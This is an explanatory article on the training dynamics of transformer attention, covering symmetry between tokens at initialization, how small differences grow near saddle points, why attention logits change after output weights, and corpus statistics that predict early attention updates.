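# How Transformers Come to Attend Differently to Different Tokens During Training

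## In what sense do tokens start out alike, and what can separate them?

Almost all large language models in use are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It differs from older designs mainly in its use of attention, a mechanism through which the representation of one token takes in information from other tokens. In a trained model, attention is selective. At a pronoun, for instance, much of the attention may go to the noun it refers to and hardly any to the commas in between. Before training, the weights are random numbers and each position in the text receives about the same share of attention.

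Training causes a transformer to attend differently to different tokens. Researchers have tried to explain how, mostly by analyzing the mathematics of transformers far smaller and simpler than the ones in use. Their explanations share a few ideas about symmetry and how small differences grow.

### Queries, keys and softmax

The model stores a list of numbers, an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers. Attention begins by multiplying every embedding in the text by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which yields a query and a key for each token. To work out how much the token at position i should take from the token at position j, the model combines the query of i with the key of j. So i is the query token, the one that is attending, and j is the key token. The dot product of the two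 lists, divided by the square root of their length d, is the attention logit:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns all the logits of one query token into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

a_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im)

The sum runs over every position m that i can attend to. In most language models these are position i itself and the positions before it, because a causal mask hides the later ones. The layer then averages the representations at those positions in proportion to their attention weights, and the output weights turn that average into a prediction. Full-size models stack dozens of layers with other components in between. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own query and key matrices.

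The model is trained to predict the next token. It assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows a stretch of text, and the loss is −ln p, which is zero when p = 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. The gradient measures how steeply the average loss rises with each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves all parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small, which gives gradient flow, a differential equation that is easier to solve than a long series of separate steps. Nothing in the procedure specifies which tokens should get attention. The query and key matrices, which are the attention parameters, change only insofar as doing so lowers the prediction loss.

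### What equal attention means

When all logits are equal, for example all zero, softmax gives every available position the same weight. This is called uniform attention. In the text "the cat the mat", with the final "mat" as the query token, four positions are available and each gets a weight of 1/4. But "the" occupies two of them, so its total weight is 1/2, while "cat" and "mat" get 1/4 each. With the second "the" as the query token, only three positions are available, and the total weight on "the" is 2/3.

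Equal weight per occurrence is therefore different from equal weight per token. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, make the distinction explicit by grouping together all positions that hold the same token. If token j occurs C_j times in the text, its total share of the attention from query token i is

C_j exp(z_ij) / Σ_m C_m exp(z_im)

where m now runs over tokens instead of positions. At zero logits the share is simply the count divided by the length of the text. In very long texts the counts settle down to token frequencies, as in the model that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analyse. A token that makes up 5 per cent of the text then receives 5 per cent of the attention before any training has taken place. To give "the", "cat" and "mat" a third each in the example, the logit for "the" would have to lie below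 the other two by ln 2, about 0.69.

A common token can receive a large total share of attention because it occurs many times. Only a change in its logit relative to other tokens' logits is evidence that training has changed how the model attends to it.

### How close to equal a real start is

Real models start with random weights rather than zeros. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes the usual GPT recipe, which draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Token embeddings therefore differ from the beginning. With hundreds of dimensions, two random embeddings are nearly at right angles, which is enough to distinguish any two tokens. Tokens start out alike in their attention logits, which the random query and key matrices scatter around zero with no built-in preference for any token.

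How tightly the logits cluster around zero depends on the scale of the random weights. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), standard scaling sends the logits towards zero as the network gets wider, so the query token at position i gives about 1/i of its attention to each position it can attend to. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives a bell curve around zero whose width depends on the initial query and key weights and need not vanish. For the GPT recipe, with embeddings of 768 numbers, normalised inputs and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a rough calculation puts a typical logit about 0.3 above or below zero. A position with a logit of 0.3 gets 1.35 times the weight of a position with a logit of zero. This difference is noticeable but small compared with those in a trained head that puts most of its weight on a single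 position. It is also random, so the favoured tokens change from head to head and from one initialisation to the next.

Most theoretical work starts from much smaller weights. Chen and colleagues draw every weight with a standard deviation ε far below one. In their model a logit is a product of four such matrices, so it is of order ε⁴. With this small initialisation, treating the logits as zero is very nearly exact. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) sets every parameter to zero at the start.

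So "near-symmetric" describes a start in which the logits are close enough to zero that attention is almost uniform, and any remaining differences between tokens come from random initialization, which gives every token the same chance of being favored.

### Which tokens count as symmetric

Symmetry between tokens is a stronger condition than near-uniform attention because it concerns the data as well as the model. Two tokens are symmetric if swapping them everywhere changes neither the model nor the probability of any text. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are nearly symmetric, since swapping them throughout a large corpus would leave the text almost as plausible, except in phrases such as "Ash Wednesday". "The" and "mat" are far from symmetric. Symmetric tokens must have the same frequency and the same co-occurrence, meaning how often each appears with other tokens.

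Transformers have two other symmetries with similar names, but neither bears on whether one token attracts more attention than another. Symmetry between positions means that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings (added signals that mark each token's position) makes the same prediction when the earlier tokens are reordered, as Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) explain in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*. Rotational symmetry of the query-key space means that applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every logit unchanged. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) remove this redundancy to help certain optimisers.

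In simplified models, theorists can make the symmetry between tokens exact. Chen and colleagues generate text from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. At each step, the chain either repeats the current token, with a fixed probability, or draws a token at random according to set frequencies. Tokens differ only in frequency, so any two equally frequent tokens are symmetric. Chen and colleagues start with one frequent token and a group of rarer tokens that are all equally frequent, then later make the rarer tokens' frequencies slightly different.

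*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser condition. Some tokens in its data come in fixed pairs, much as "Alan" often precedes "Turing", and the data distribution must stay the same under every relabelling that keeps paired tokens paired. Swapping "Alan" with "Isaac" would change the distribution unless "Turing" were also swapped with "Newton".

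### Why equal tokens stay equal

If two tokens are symmetric in the data and have identical parameters at the start, training cannot pull them apart. The proof is short.

Let θ be the full list of parameters, and let a and b be two tokens. Let Sθ be the same list with the embeddings of a and b swapped, and with the output weights used to predict a and b swapped as well. The query and key matrices, which all tokens share, do not change.

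1. Swap a and b in the model and in the text at once. Every position then holds the same numbers as before, so the logits, the attention weights and the probability of the correct next token are all unchanged. The loss of Sθ on the swapped text equals the loss of θ on the original.
2. If the data are symmetric, the swapped text is exactly as likely as the original. On average over the data, swapping the text makes no difference, which leaves L(Sθ) = L(θ) for every θ.
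3. A loss that is the same at mirrored points has mirrored slopes there. In symbols, ∇L(Sθ) = S∇L(θ).
4. Now suppose a and b have equal parameters, so that Sθ = θ. Step 3 becomes ∇L(θ) = S∇L(θ). The entries of the gradient for a equal its entries for b.
5. A step of gradient descent subtracts equal amounts from equal numbers. The tokens still have equal parameters afterwards, step 4 applies again, and so on for as long as training lasts.

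If tokens a and b have equal embeddings, they have equal keys, so every query token i gives them equal logits, z_ia = z_ib, throughout training. Chen and colleagues prove this for gradient flow. Swapping the two tokens' embeddings along the path through parameter space gives a path that solves the same equation from the same starting point. The equation has only one solution from each starting point, so the two paths are identical.

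The argument holds for the average over all data. In practice, each update uses a small batch, in which token a may occur three times and token b once. This difference in the data is enough to push the two tokens slightly apart.

A model trained on symmetric data can still learn selective attention. Musat and colleagues give every token a fixed embedding at right angles to all the others, so symmetry constrains the logits without making the tokens identical. If a and b are interchangeable, a third token must give them equal logits, and z_aa must equal z_bb, but z_aa can differ from z_ab. The model may therefore learn to attend from each token to earlier copies of it. The tasks in the paper reward this, because the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This rule works for any labelling of the vocabulary. However, training on symmetric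 data from a symmetric start can never make the model favour one of several interchangeable tokens over the others.

A similar conclusion holds when the embeddings start out random, as they do in any real model. Suppose the data are symmetric between a and b, and training from some random start ends with more attention on a. Swapping the two tokens' initial embeddings gives an equally likely start, and by the same reasoning, training from there ends with more attention on b. So over many runs, a comes out ahead about as often as b. If the same tokens get more attention in run after run, the cause must be in the data.

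A variant of the rule applies to attention heads. Since the outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, swapping two heads never changes the prediction, whatever the data. Heads that start out identical therefore stay identical. Han and Ghoshdastidar describe the result for a transformer that has to detect whether a certain symbol occurs in a string. If all H heads start from zero, each ends up with the same attention and with an output weight of 2/H on that symbol. A single head would have a weight of 2, so the H heads together compute the same output as one head.

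### How a small difference grows

Breaking the symmetry therefore requires a difference in either the data or the random initialization. This difference can be tiny at first, and whether it matters depends on whether training shrinks or magnifies it.

Let x be the difference between tokens a and b along some direction, such as the difference in one coordinate of their embeddings. If the data are symmetric between a and b, the loss is the same for x and −x. A smooth loss with this property has zero slope at x = 0, so training doesn't separate the tokens if x is exactly zero. A small difference shrinks during training if x = 0 is a local minimum and grows if it is a local maximum.

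A parameter setting where the gradient is zero in every direction is a critical point. If the loss can still fall in some direction, the critical point is a saddle point, by analogy with a mountain pass, which is the lowest spot along the ridge and the highest on the road across it. A direction in which small displacements grow exponentially is an unstable direction. Near a saddle point, the displacement x along such a direction obeys

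dx/dt = μx

where μ is the growth rate, larger the more sharply the loss bends downwards. The solution is x(t) = x(0) exp(μt), and the time needed to grow from one size to another is the logarithm of their ratio divided by μ. From 0.000001 to 0.1 the ratio is 100,000 and the time about 11.5/μ. From 0.001 it is 4.6/μ. Making the initial difference a thousand times larger saves only 6.9/μ, or 60 per cent of the wait. In terms of training steps, with μ = 1 and a step size of 0.001, the two waits last about 11,500 and 4,600 steps.

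For most of that time, x stays close to zero. Halfway through the longer wait, it has reached only 0.0003. The last tenfold increase, from 0.01 to 0.1, takes 2.3/μ, a fifth of the total. A loss curve governed by such growth stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly, even though the rate μ is constant. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) summarises work on networks with small initialisation in which training moves from one saddle point to the next in this way, with a plateau at each. Researchers have proved this for certain simple networks, but following the whole sequence in deeper ones remains an open problem.

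The linear equation is an approximation that holds only while x is small. Chen and colleagues bound the error and show that if training starts at distance ε from a saddle point, the equation describes the motion well for a time proportional to log(1/ε), after which the neglected terms become important. They also show that the fastest-growing direction comes to dominate. For example, if two displacements start at 0.000001 and grow at rates of 1 and 0.5, by time 11.5 the first has reached 0.1 and the second only 0.0003. Random initial noise has no preferred direction, but it contains a bit of every direction, so the displacement that grows from it lies mostly along the most unstable one, which depends on the loss and therefore on the data.

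Musat and colleagues prove that a model that starts exactly symmetric, in their sense, stays symmetric throughout training. They have no proof for models that start close to symmetric. In their experiments, models with ordinary random initialization moved closer to the symmetric set during training, which means that much of the initial randomness faded instead of growing.

### Amplified noise and separation by the data

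An asymmetry in the data changes the equation. If one token is more frequent or more useful for prediction than the other, there can be a push on their difference even when the difference is zero. Call it h:

dx/dt = μx + h

The sign of x(0) + h/μ now determines which token ends up ahead. Take μ = 1 and a random start that slightly favours b, with x(0) = −0.000001. If the data push towards a with h = 0.0001, x turns positive almost at once and reaches 0.1 after a time of about 6.9. If h is only 0.00000001, x reaches −0.1 after about 11.5, so b ends up ahead even though the data favoured a. This model reduces the millions of numbers in training to one, but it shows why the data have more influence on the outcome when the random start is smaller. It also shows why the token that ends up ahead varies with the random seed when amplified noise decides the outcome, but not when the data push strongly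 towards one token.

In a full model the two causes usually work together. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies several heads that must find the one informative position in a sequence of noise. The signal at that position has a constant component and others that vary from sequence to sequence. All the heads first move together towards the constant component. They then stay near a saddle point for a while before they separate and learn the varying components, starting with the one of largest variance. Under gradient flow, identical heads would stay identical, so the separation depends on random initialization or the randomness of the batches. Chance therefore influences which head learns each component and when, although the data determine what there is to learn and in what order.

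Their timing follows the logarithmic rule. In a space of D dimensions, a random vector overlaps with any given direction by roughly 1/√D, or 0.01 for D = 10,000. The time this overlap takes to grow to order one is proportional to log D. In a simulation of that size with two heads, the common movement began around time 1 and the separation at about time 10. The exact moment varied between runs. Sagitova and colleagues had to use the actual initial values in their equations to make theory and simulation agree.

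It can be hard to predict from a transformer's random initialization which solution it will learn. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on a task that any two of the heads can solve together, which allows three solutions. They varied two initial parameters and recorded which solution the model learned. One solution tended to win when its own parameters started out large, but another did better when a parameter it does not use started out large. This can happen because the solutions compete for the same heads, so strengthening one can hold back a second and thereby help the third.

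Sometimes an asymmetric solution is better than any symmetric one. In *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026), tokens are points spread evenly over a sphere, so the data favour no direction. A head of certain sizes (1, 4, 9 or 16 dimensions) can treat all directions alike without wasting capacity. At most other sizes, it has lower error if it handles some directions well and neglects others, and the data don't determine which. The paper used only three random seeds, so it leaves open whether training picks all orientations equally often.

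Perfect ties of this kind are rare in ordinary text, because hardly any two tokens have the same frequency and appear in the same contexts. But small asymmetries can still take a long time to show. Chen and colleagues examine a vocabulary of three tokens, one frequent and two rare. When the rare tokens are exactly equal in frequency, training can settle at a critical point where μ is zero for the direction that would separate them, so a difference between them neither fades nor grows, at least to first order. Shifting a small amount of frequency δ from one to the other makes this direction unstable under mild conditions. The growth rate is proportional to δ, so halving δ doubles the time a difference takes to grow by a given factor. The data determine this rate, while the random initialization leaves a small difference that grows until the rare tokens separate.

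## Why does attention change later than the output weights?

Training changes an attention logit only if doing so improves the prediction. Shifting attention from one token to another has no effect when both contribute the same thing to the prediction, and at the start of training their contributions are nearly the same. Attention therefore changes little until the output weights make those contributions differ.

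### The gradient on an attention logit

Take one query token i. The attention layer averages what the tokens contribute, so the score the model gives to the correct next token is

f = Σ_j a_ij c_j

Here c_j is what the token at position j would add to that score if it had all the attention. Its size depends on the output weights. Because attention weights sum to one, raising the logit z_ik raises a_ik at the rate a_ik(1 − a_ik) and lowers every other weight a_ij at the rate a_ij a_ik. Multiplying each change by the matching contribution and adding up gives

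∂f/∂z_ik = a_ik (c_k − c̄)

where c̄ = Σ_j a_ij c_j is the average contribution under the current attention weights. The loss is −ln p, with p the probability of the correct token, and it falls at the rate 1 − p as f rises. Gradient descent therefore pushes z_ik in proportion to

(1 − p) a_ik (c_k − c̄)

The factor 1 − p is the prediction error. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra derive the general form in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), where tokens also affect the scores of wrong answers. A token's contribution is what it adds to the correct answer's score minus the average of what it adds to every answer's score, weighted by the answers' predicted probabilities. This difference already includes the prediction error.

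Suppose four tokens each have an attention weight of 1/4. One raises the correct answer's score by 0.4 and the others don't change it, so the average contribution is 0.1. Before scaling by the prediction error, the push on the useful token's attention score is 1/4 × (0.4 − 0.1) = +0.075, and the push on each of the others is 1/4 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.025. With a step size of 1 and an error close to 1, the useful token's attention weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.27.

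If all four tokens raised the score by 0.4, the average would also be 0.4, so every push would be zero. Attention changes only when the tokens' contributions differ, no matter how large those contributions are.

### What the output weights can learn first

The output weights can change from the start of training. The weight that links a context token to the correct answer gets a push of (1 − p) a_ij, which is about 1/4 in the example even when all output weights are zero. Within a single text, the weights for all four tokens get the same push. They become different over many texts because some tokens occur with that answer more often than others. If the tokens' contributions start at zero and grow in proportion to time, the attention logits at first grow only in proportion to time squared.

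Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of this idea in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They studied LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, with attention added for translation. In their account, the model first learns which input word goes with which output word while attention is still uniform. This knowledge then leads the model to attend to the input words that predict the output. For a simplified model, they showed that the link between an input word and an output word initially grows according to how often the two co-occur, compared with the input word's average co-occurrence across all output words.

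To test the first half of the account, they trained a model with its attention frozen at uniform and checked whether the word associations it learned predicted where a normally trained model attends. On a German–English translation dataset, the word that received the most attention in the normal model was among the top 5 per cent of words by association in 36 per cent of cases, against 7 per cent by chance. On film reviews, it was in 53 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent by chance. So co-occurrence explains a good part of where attention ends up, but far from all of it.

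Snell and colleagues also built training data on which the account predicts failure. The model had to copy inputs that were all reorderings of the same 40 words. Each input word therefore co-occurs equally often with each output word, so the counts carry no information about which words match. The model sometimes failed to learn this seemingly trivial task. When they instead drew the 40 words from a set of 60, so that the words varied from one input to the next, it succeeded in all 20 runs. Copying needs the same attention pattern in both cases, so the lack of co-occurrence information likely caused the failures.

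Learning which word predicts which is not always enough for a model to learn attention, though. In another experiment, the model had to rearrange the words into a fixed scrambled order. It always failed, even though the co-occurrence information was the same as in the copying task, where it succeeded, because LSTMs learn left-to-right attention much more easily than a scrambled pattern.

The token that best predicts the answer on its own also should not always get the most attention. Snell and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, the first of which is correct. Token A adds nothing to any answer's score. Token B adds −10 to the second answer's score and +5 to the third's, and token C does the reverse. Full attention on A gives the correct answer a probability of 1/3, and full attention on B or C gives less than 1 per cent. But splitting attention equally between B and C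 gives 86 per cent, because their errors partly cancel. Starting from uniform attention, the general gradient correctly raises the attention logits of B and C and lowers that of A.

### Detecting one symbol in a string of any length

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the order of learning matters for a one-layer transformer that has to detect a target symbol s. The alphabet has d symbols, any of which may be the target. Strings have no maximum length and average d − 1 symbols, and half of them contain s. An extra token at the front attends to the whole string. The model multiplies each symbol's share of attention by that symbol's output weight, adds up the products and subtracts 1. The answer should be +1 if s is present and −1 otherwise. An output weight of 2 on s and 0 on everything else solves the task, as long as almost all attention goes to s whenever it occurs.

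Training only the output weights cannot achieve this. Suppose attention is uniform and s occurs once in a string of 49 symbols. Then s receives 1/49 of the attention, so an output weight of 2 gives 2/49 − 1, or about −0.96, which is close to the −1 for a string without s. A weight of 98 would give +1, but the one-symbol string "s" would then score 97. The same problem arises with other fixed attention patterns whenever the target symbol has the lowest attention logit.

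Training only the attention weights fails for a different reason. Suppose the target symbol s has the lowest output weight. The model's answer is a weighted average of output weights, minus 1, so adding s to a string can never raise it, whatever the attention logits are. But the correct answer rises from −1 to +1 when s is added to a string without it.

The third proof covers a single attention step from uniform attention, followed by any amount of training of the output weights. This order works for some ordinary neural networks, where one step on the first layer is enough to find useful features. Here, Han and Ghoshdastidar consider how much the step would change each of the d symbols' own logit if that symbol were the target. These changes sum to zero for any initial output weights, so at least one symbol's logit does not rise when it is the target. The output weights then run into the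 problem of long strings again.

These proofs show that for some target the loss stays above a fixed lower bound. The bound is 1/32 for attention only, 1/864 for output only and 1/6912 for attention first, all small compared with the loss of 1 for a model whose output weights are all zero. The proofs therefore rule out near-perfect learning but not a fairly good approximation.

A scheme with three phases does work for every target:

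1. Take one gradient step on the output weights, with attention uniform. For d = 50 and a step size of 10, the weight on s rises from 0 to 0.4 and every other weight to about 0.2. The others rise too because strings that contain s also contain other symbols.
2. Take one large step on the attention logits, with the output weights frozen. The logit of s goes up, and each of the other 49 goes down by 1/49 as much. After this step nearly all attention goes to s when it is present.
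3. Train the output weights until the loss is as low as required.

The proof requires a very large step size for attention. For d = 50 and a target loss of 0.01, it has to exceed 50,000, although about 1,000 was enough in the experiments. Nobody trains a model this way, but the scheme shows that one early step on the output weights provides all the information needed to train attention.

When both layers are trained together in the ordinary way, they change in a similar order, even though the training procedure doesn't impose it. In an experiment with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. The gap between the target's share of attention and the largest other share reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. The output weight on s rose above its final value, then fell back as attention concentrated, which the three-phase analysis doesn't explain.

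### Where the order holds on other tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the training orders on six tasks, with 50 runs each. In OR, a string must contain at least one of two targets, and in AND it must contain both. In even pairs, the model must tell whether a string of a's and b's begins and ends with the same letter. In the in-context bigram task, the model finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts what followed it. In the last task, the model predicts a number from the only informative position out of ten. The table gives test accuracy from random starts, except in the last column, which gives test loss.

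| What is trained | One symbol | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigram | One position (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output step, then attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
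| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The three-phase scheme matches joint training on every task except AND, where training attention alone does just as well. AND needs more than one head, so the model had four, all with random output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some of these heads favour a target symbol by chance, which moves their attention in a useful direction from the first step. The phased schemes also tended to give one of the two targets too little attention, even though their attention phase on this task had 1,250 steps instead of one. When both layers trained together on AND, the output weights still separated first.

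The delay can evidently be very short. In the even pairs task, a partial exception, the output weights led only briefly under joint training before attention grew just as fast and finished first. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) also analyse this task in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* and describe a first phase in which both layers grow rapidly.

### Two phases in recognising a pair of words

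*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention can change later than the output weights even when both train at the same time. Its one-layer transformer must decide whether two target words, such as "Bob" and "banana", both appear in a text. Every text also contains one common token, comparable to "the", and the rest is random filler. All the attention matrices and the linear output layer start from random values.

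In the first phase, attention stays close to its initial values while the output layer learns positive scores for the two targets and a negative score for the common token. For example, with scores of +1, +1 and −1.5, a text with both targets gets +0.5, a text with one gets −0.5 and a text with neither gets −1.5. By the end of this phase, the model classifies every training text correctly, but by small margins, so the loss is still high.

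In the second phase, attention and the output weights change together. Each target word attends more to the other target word and less to the common token, which widens the margins and brings the loss close to zero. The order is the same as in symbol detection, but attention has a different role because the texts here have a fixed length. Uniform attention is enough for correct answers, and selective attention makes them more confident.

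The proof also gives the growth rates. With the starting scales Yang and colleagues assume, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the output scores initially grow at a rate of order m, where m is the network's width. At the start of the second phase, the query-key products grow at a rate of order 1/(L²√m), where L is the length of the text. At least under this scaling, the delay is therefore longer for wider networks and longer texts.

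### Does the delay depend on output weights near zero?

If the output weights start at exactly zero, the first gradient for the attention weights is also zero. Very small weights throughout the model prolong the delay, because the attention logits are products of small numbers. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, expand the loss of a one-layer transformer whose weights all start at a small scale ε. The largest term that depends on the weights is of order ε³ and contains no query or key matrices, so those matrices barely change until the other weights have grown.

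But the delay doesn't require output weights that start near zero. Larger random output weights change attention immediately, but in directions unrelated to the task. The proof that attention-first training fails covers output weights of any size. In the experiments on one symbol and OR, which began with random weights, training attention first or alone moved it towards the wrong symbols. Attention can become useful only after the output weights separate tokens in a way that fits the data.

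A model with more heads can start with such output weights by chance. Snell and colleagues found something similar in their copying task, using random initialisations from which a single head had either failed or succeeded. A model with eight heads usually failed if all eight started from failed initialisations, but one head with a successful initialisation was usually enough for the model to succeed. Han and Ghoshdastidar expect the order of training to matter most in narrow, shallow models, and they leave open how many heads a model needs before attention can learn first.

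The relative learning rates of attention and the output weights also matter. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) derive equations for a one-layer model that starts from zero, in which the attention logits grow in proportion to the output weights. The output weights therefore move first, however high the learning rate for attention. After that, changes in either layer reduce the same prediction error. The gradient on attention is zero at the start because the tokens' contributions are equal, and it shrinks again as the error disappears. If the output weights remove the error quickly, attention has little time to become selective.

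In their simulation, 5 of 55 context positions were informative, so uniform attention gave them 9 per cent of the weight. When attention learned 100 times as fast as the output weights, the share rose to nearly 100 per cent. When attention learned at a hundredth of the speed, it stayed close to uniform, yet the loss still went to zero. Vashisht and Ramaswamy saw a similar effect in a six-layer model trained to answer questions about a text. Multiplying the learning rate of the query and key matrices by 20 raised the share of cases in which attention concentrated on the relevant words from 13 to 43 per cent, but raised the test F1 score only from 56.1 to 56.9. A delay can become permanent if uniform attention is good enough for the task. In symbol detection it is not, so some error remains until attention changes.

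Although attention starts changing later than the output weights, it can settle sooner. In the even-pairs analysis by Huang and colleagues, attention hardly changes after the first phase, while the output layer continues to learn. Agarwal and colleagues also report that attention often settles early, while training continues to refine the content it gathers.

The delay may help explain why a transformer's loss sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks and identified slow learning of the right attention pattern as a main cause of such plateaus. Attention was already improving before the loss fell, and directly intervening on it changed how long the plateau lasted. During the plateau, the models also produced repetitive output and nearly parallel internal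 representations of different tokens. Gopalani and Hu found both symptoms early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo too. This is consistent with slow attention learning in larger models, but the evidence is indirect because other problems could produce the same symptoms.

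## What do the first attention updates on real text contain?

How training changes an attention logit depends on how much each token contributes to the correct prediction. On an artificial task, such as finding one symbol in a string, the researcher decides which tokens are useful, but in ordinary text this depends on which words occur together. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh, Fang and Li prove, without assuming anything about the language, that early in training every weight matrix is close to a matrix of corpus statistics multiplied by a number that depends only on the learning rate and the number of steps.

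### A model with one logit for every pair of words

The transformer in the theorem has several layers, each with one attention head, and a causal mask. Each token is represented by a fixed one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else, so a single matrix W can replace the query and key matrices. In the first layer, the entry of W in row i and column j is the attention logit z_ij, apart from a separate learned term for the distance between the two tokens' positions. Row i therefore lists how strongly query token i attends to every token in the vocabulary.

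Two further sets of weights come after attention. Each layer uses a value matrix to transform the average that attention computes, then adds the result to the query token's representation. After the last layer, the output matrix turns this representation into a score for each possible next word.

When all weights start at zero, only the output matrix changes in the first step. The value matrices change in the second step and attention in the third, because the gradient of each contains the earlier matrices as factors. During these steps the model still predicts all words with nearly equal probability and attends almost uniformly. The gradients therefore depend almost entirely on the training text, so a formula can describe them.

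### Three statistics of a small corpus

Take a corpus of four sentences:

- ponds hold fish
- ponds contain fish
- nests shelter eggs
- nests protect eggs

Each sentence has T = 2 positions at which the model predicts the next word, so there are eight predictions. The vocabulary has M = 8 words. P(i) is the share of the eight positions where word i appears, which is 2/8 for "ponds" and 1/8 for "hold".

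The simplest statistic concerns next-word pairs:

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/M

P(j | i) is how often j comes directly after i. The subtracted term is what the first term would be if every word were equally likely to follow. "Hold" is always followed by "fish", so B(hold, fish) = 0.125 − 0.016 = 0.109, while B(hold, eggs) = −0.016. Im and colleagues tested the theorem on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, where "red" has high B values with "ball", "car" and "dress".

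Interchangeability measures whether two words come after the same words:

S(i, j) = Σ_k B(k, i) B(k, j)

"Hold" and "contain" both follow "ponds", so S(hold, contain) is positive, at 0.011. "Hold" and "shelter" follow different words, and S(hold, shelter) is −0.005. Without the subtracted terms, S(i, j) is the product of the two words' frequencies and the similarity of the words that precede them. In TinyStories, "happy" tends to follow the same words as "sad", "excited" and "scared", so S captures grammatical role more than meaning.

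The context statistic looks further back than one word:

Φ(i, j) = (1/T) Σ_t (1/t) Σ_{m≤t} P(word t+1 is i and word m is j) − μ_j

Φ(i, j) measures how much of the text before i consists of j, averaged over all positions. Subtracting μ_j, the average of the column for j, makes each column sum to zero. "Ponds" makes up half of the text before "fish" in two of the four sentences, so Φ(fish, ponds) = 0.125 − 0.047 = 0.078. The value is 0.055 for "hold", which comes before "fish" in only one sentence, and −0.047 for "nests". In TinyStories, the words with high values for "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "water".

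The output matrix starts out proportional to B, so the model first learns which word tends to follow which. The value matrix combines Φ and B, and maps a context word to the words that usually come just before whatever tends to appear later in the text. So attending to "ponds" has a similar effect to having just read "hold" or "contain", and the output matrix then raises the score of "fish".

### Building the attention formula

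Im and colleagues construct the attention statistic, Q, in three steps. In the example used here, the model has read "ponds hold" and should predict "fish".

1. **Score every earlier word against the correct next word.** The score of context word x for next word y is G(y, x) = Σ_m S(y, m) Φ(m, x). It is high if x tends to come before words that are interchangeable with y. For "fish", the score of "ponds" is 0.00208 and that of "hold" is 0.00165. "Ponds" comes before "fish" in twice as many sentences, which outweighs a deduction for also coming before the verbs.
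2. **Compare the words that are available.** The causal mask leaves the first t positions, here two. Subtracting the average score, 0.00186, and dividing by t gives about +0.00011 for "ponds" and −0.00011 for "hold".
3. **Assign the result to the query token and average.** The query token is the word directly before the one to be predicted, here "hold". Adding up the results for each pair of query and key token and dividing by the eight positions gives Q(hold, ponds) = +0.000013 and Q(hold, hold) = −0.000013.

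For N sequences, the whole formula is

Q(i, j) = (1/NT) Σ (1/t) [G(y, j) − Ḡ]

where the sum runs over every position t that holds query token i and, for each of these, every copy of j among the first t words. Ḡ is the average score of those t words. After s steps with learning rate η, the attention matrix is approximately

W ≈ [3·C(s,4) + 2·C(s,3)] η⁴ Q

where C(s,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s. After three steps this equals 2η⁴Q, the first nonzero value.

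This is the general gradient on an attention logit, a_ik(c_k − c̄), with the attention weight a_ik still at 1/t and the contribution c_k equal to the score G up to a constant. G stands in for c_k because it measures what a context word adds to the correct answer's score after the word passes through the value and output matrices.

If the vocabulary also included "frogs", and "frogs" often followed "hold" and "contain", the contexts of "frogs" would also count towards the scores for "fish". A word can therefore gain attention for a prediction even if it has rarely appeared before that next word.

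### Why different contexts give different rows

"Hold" and "shelter" are equally frequent in the small corpus, and both have a row of zeros at the start. After the first nonzero update, the row for "hold" has a positive entry for "ponds" and zero for "nests", while the row for "shelter" has the reverse. Each row is an average over the places where its query token occurs, so it depends on the words before that token and the word after it.

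By contrast, swapping "hold" and "contain" throughout the corpus yields the same four sentences, so their rows must match once the two words' columns are also swapped, and they do. Both words attend more to "ponds" and less to themselves.

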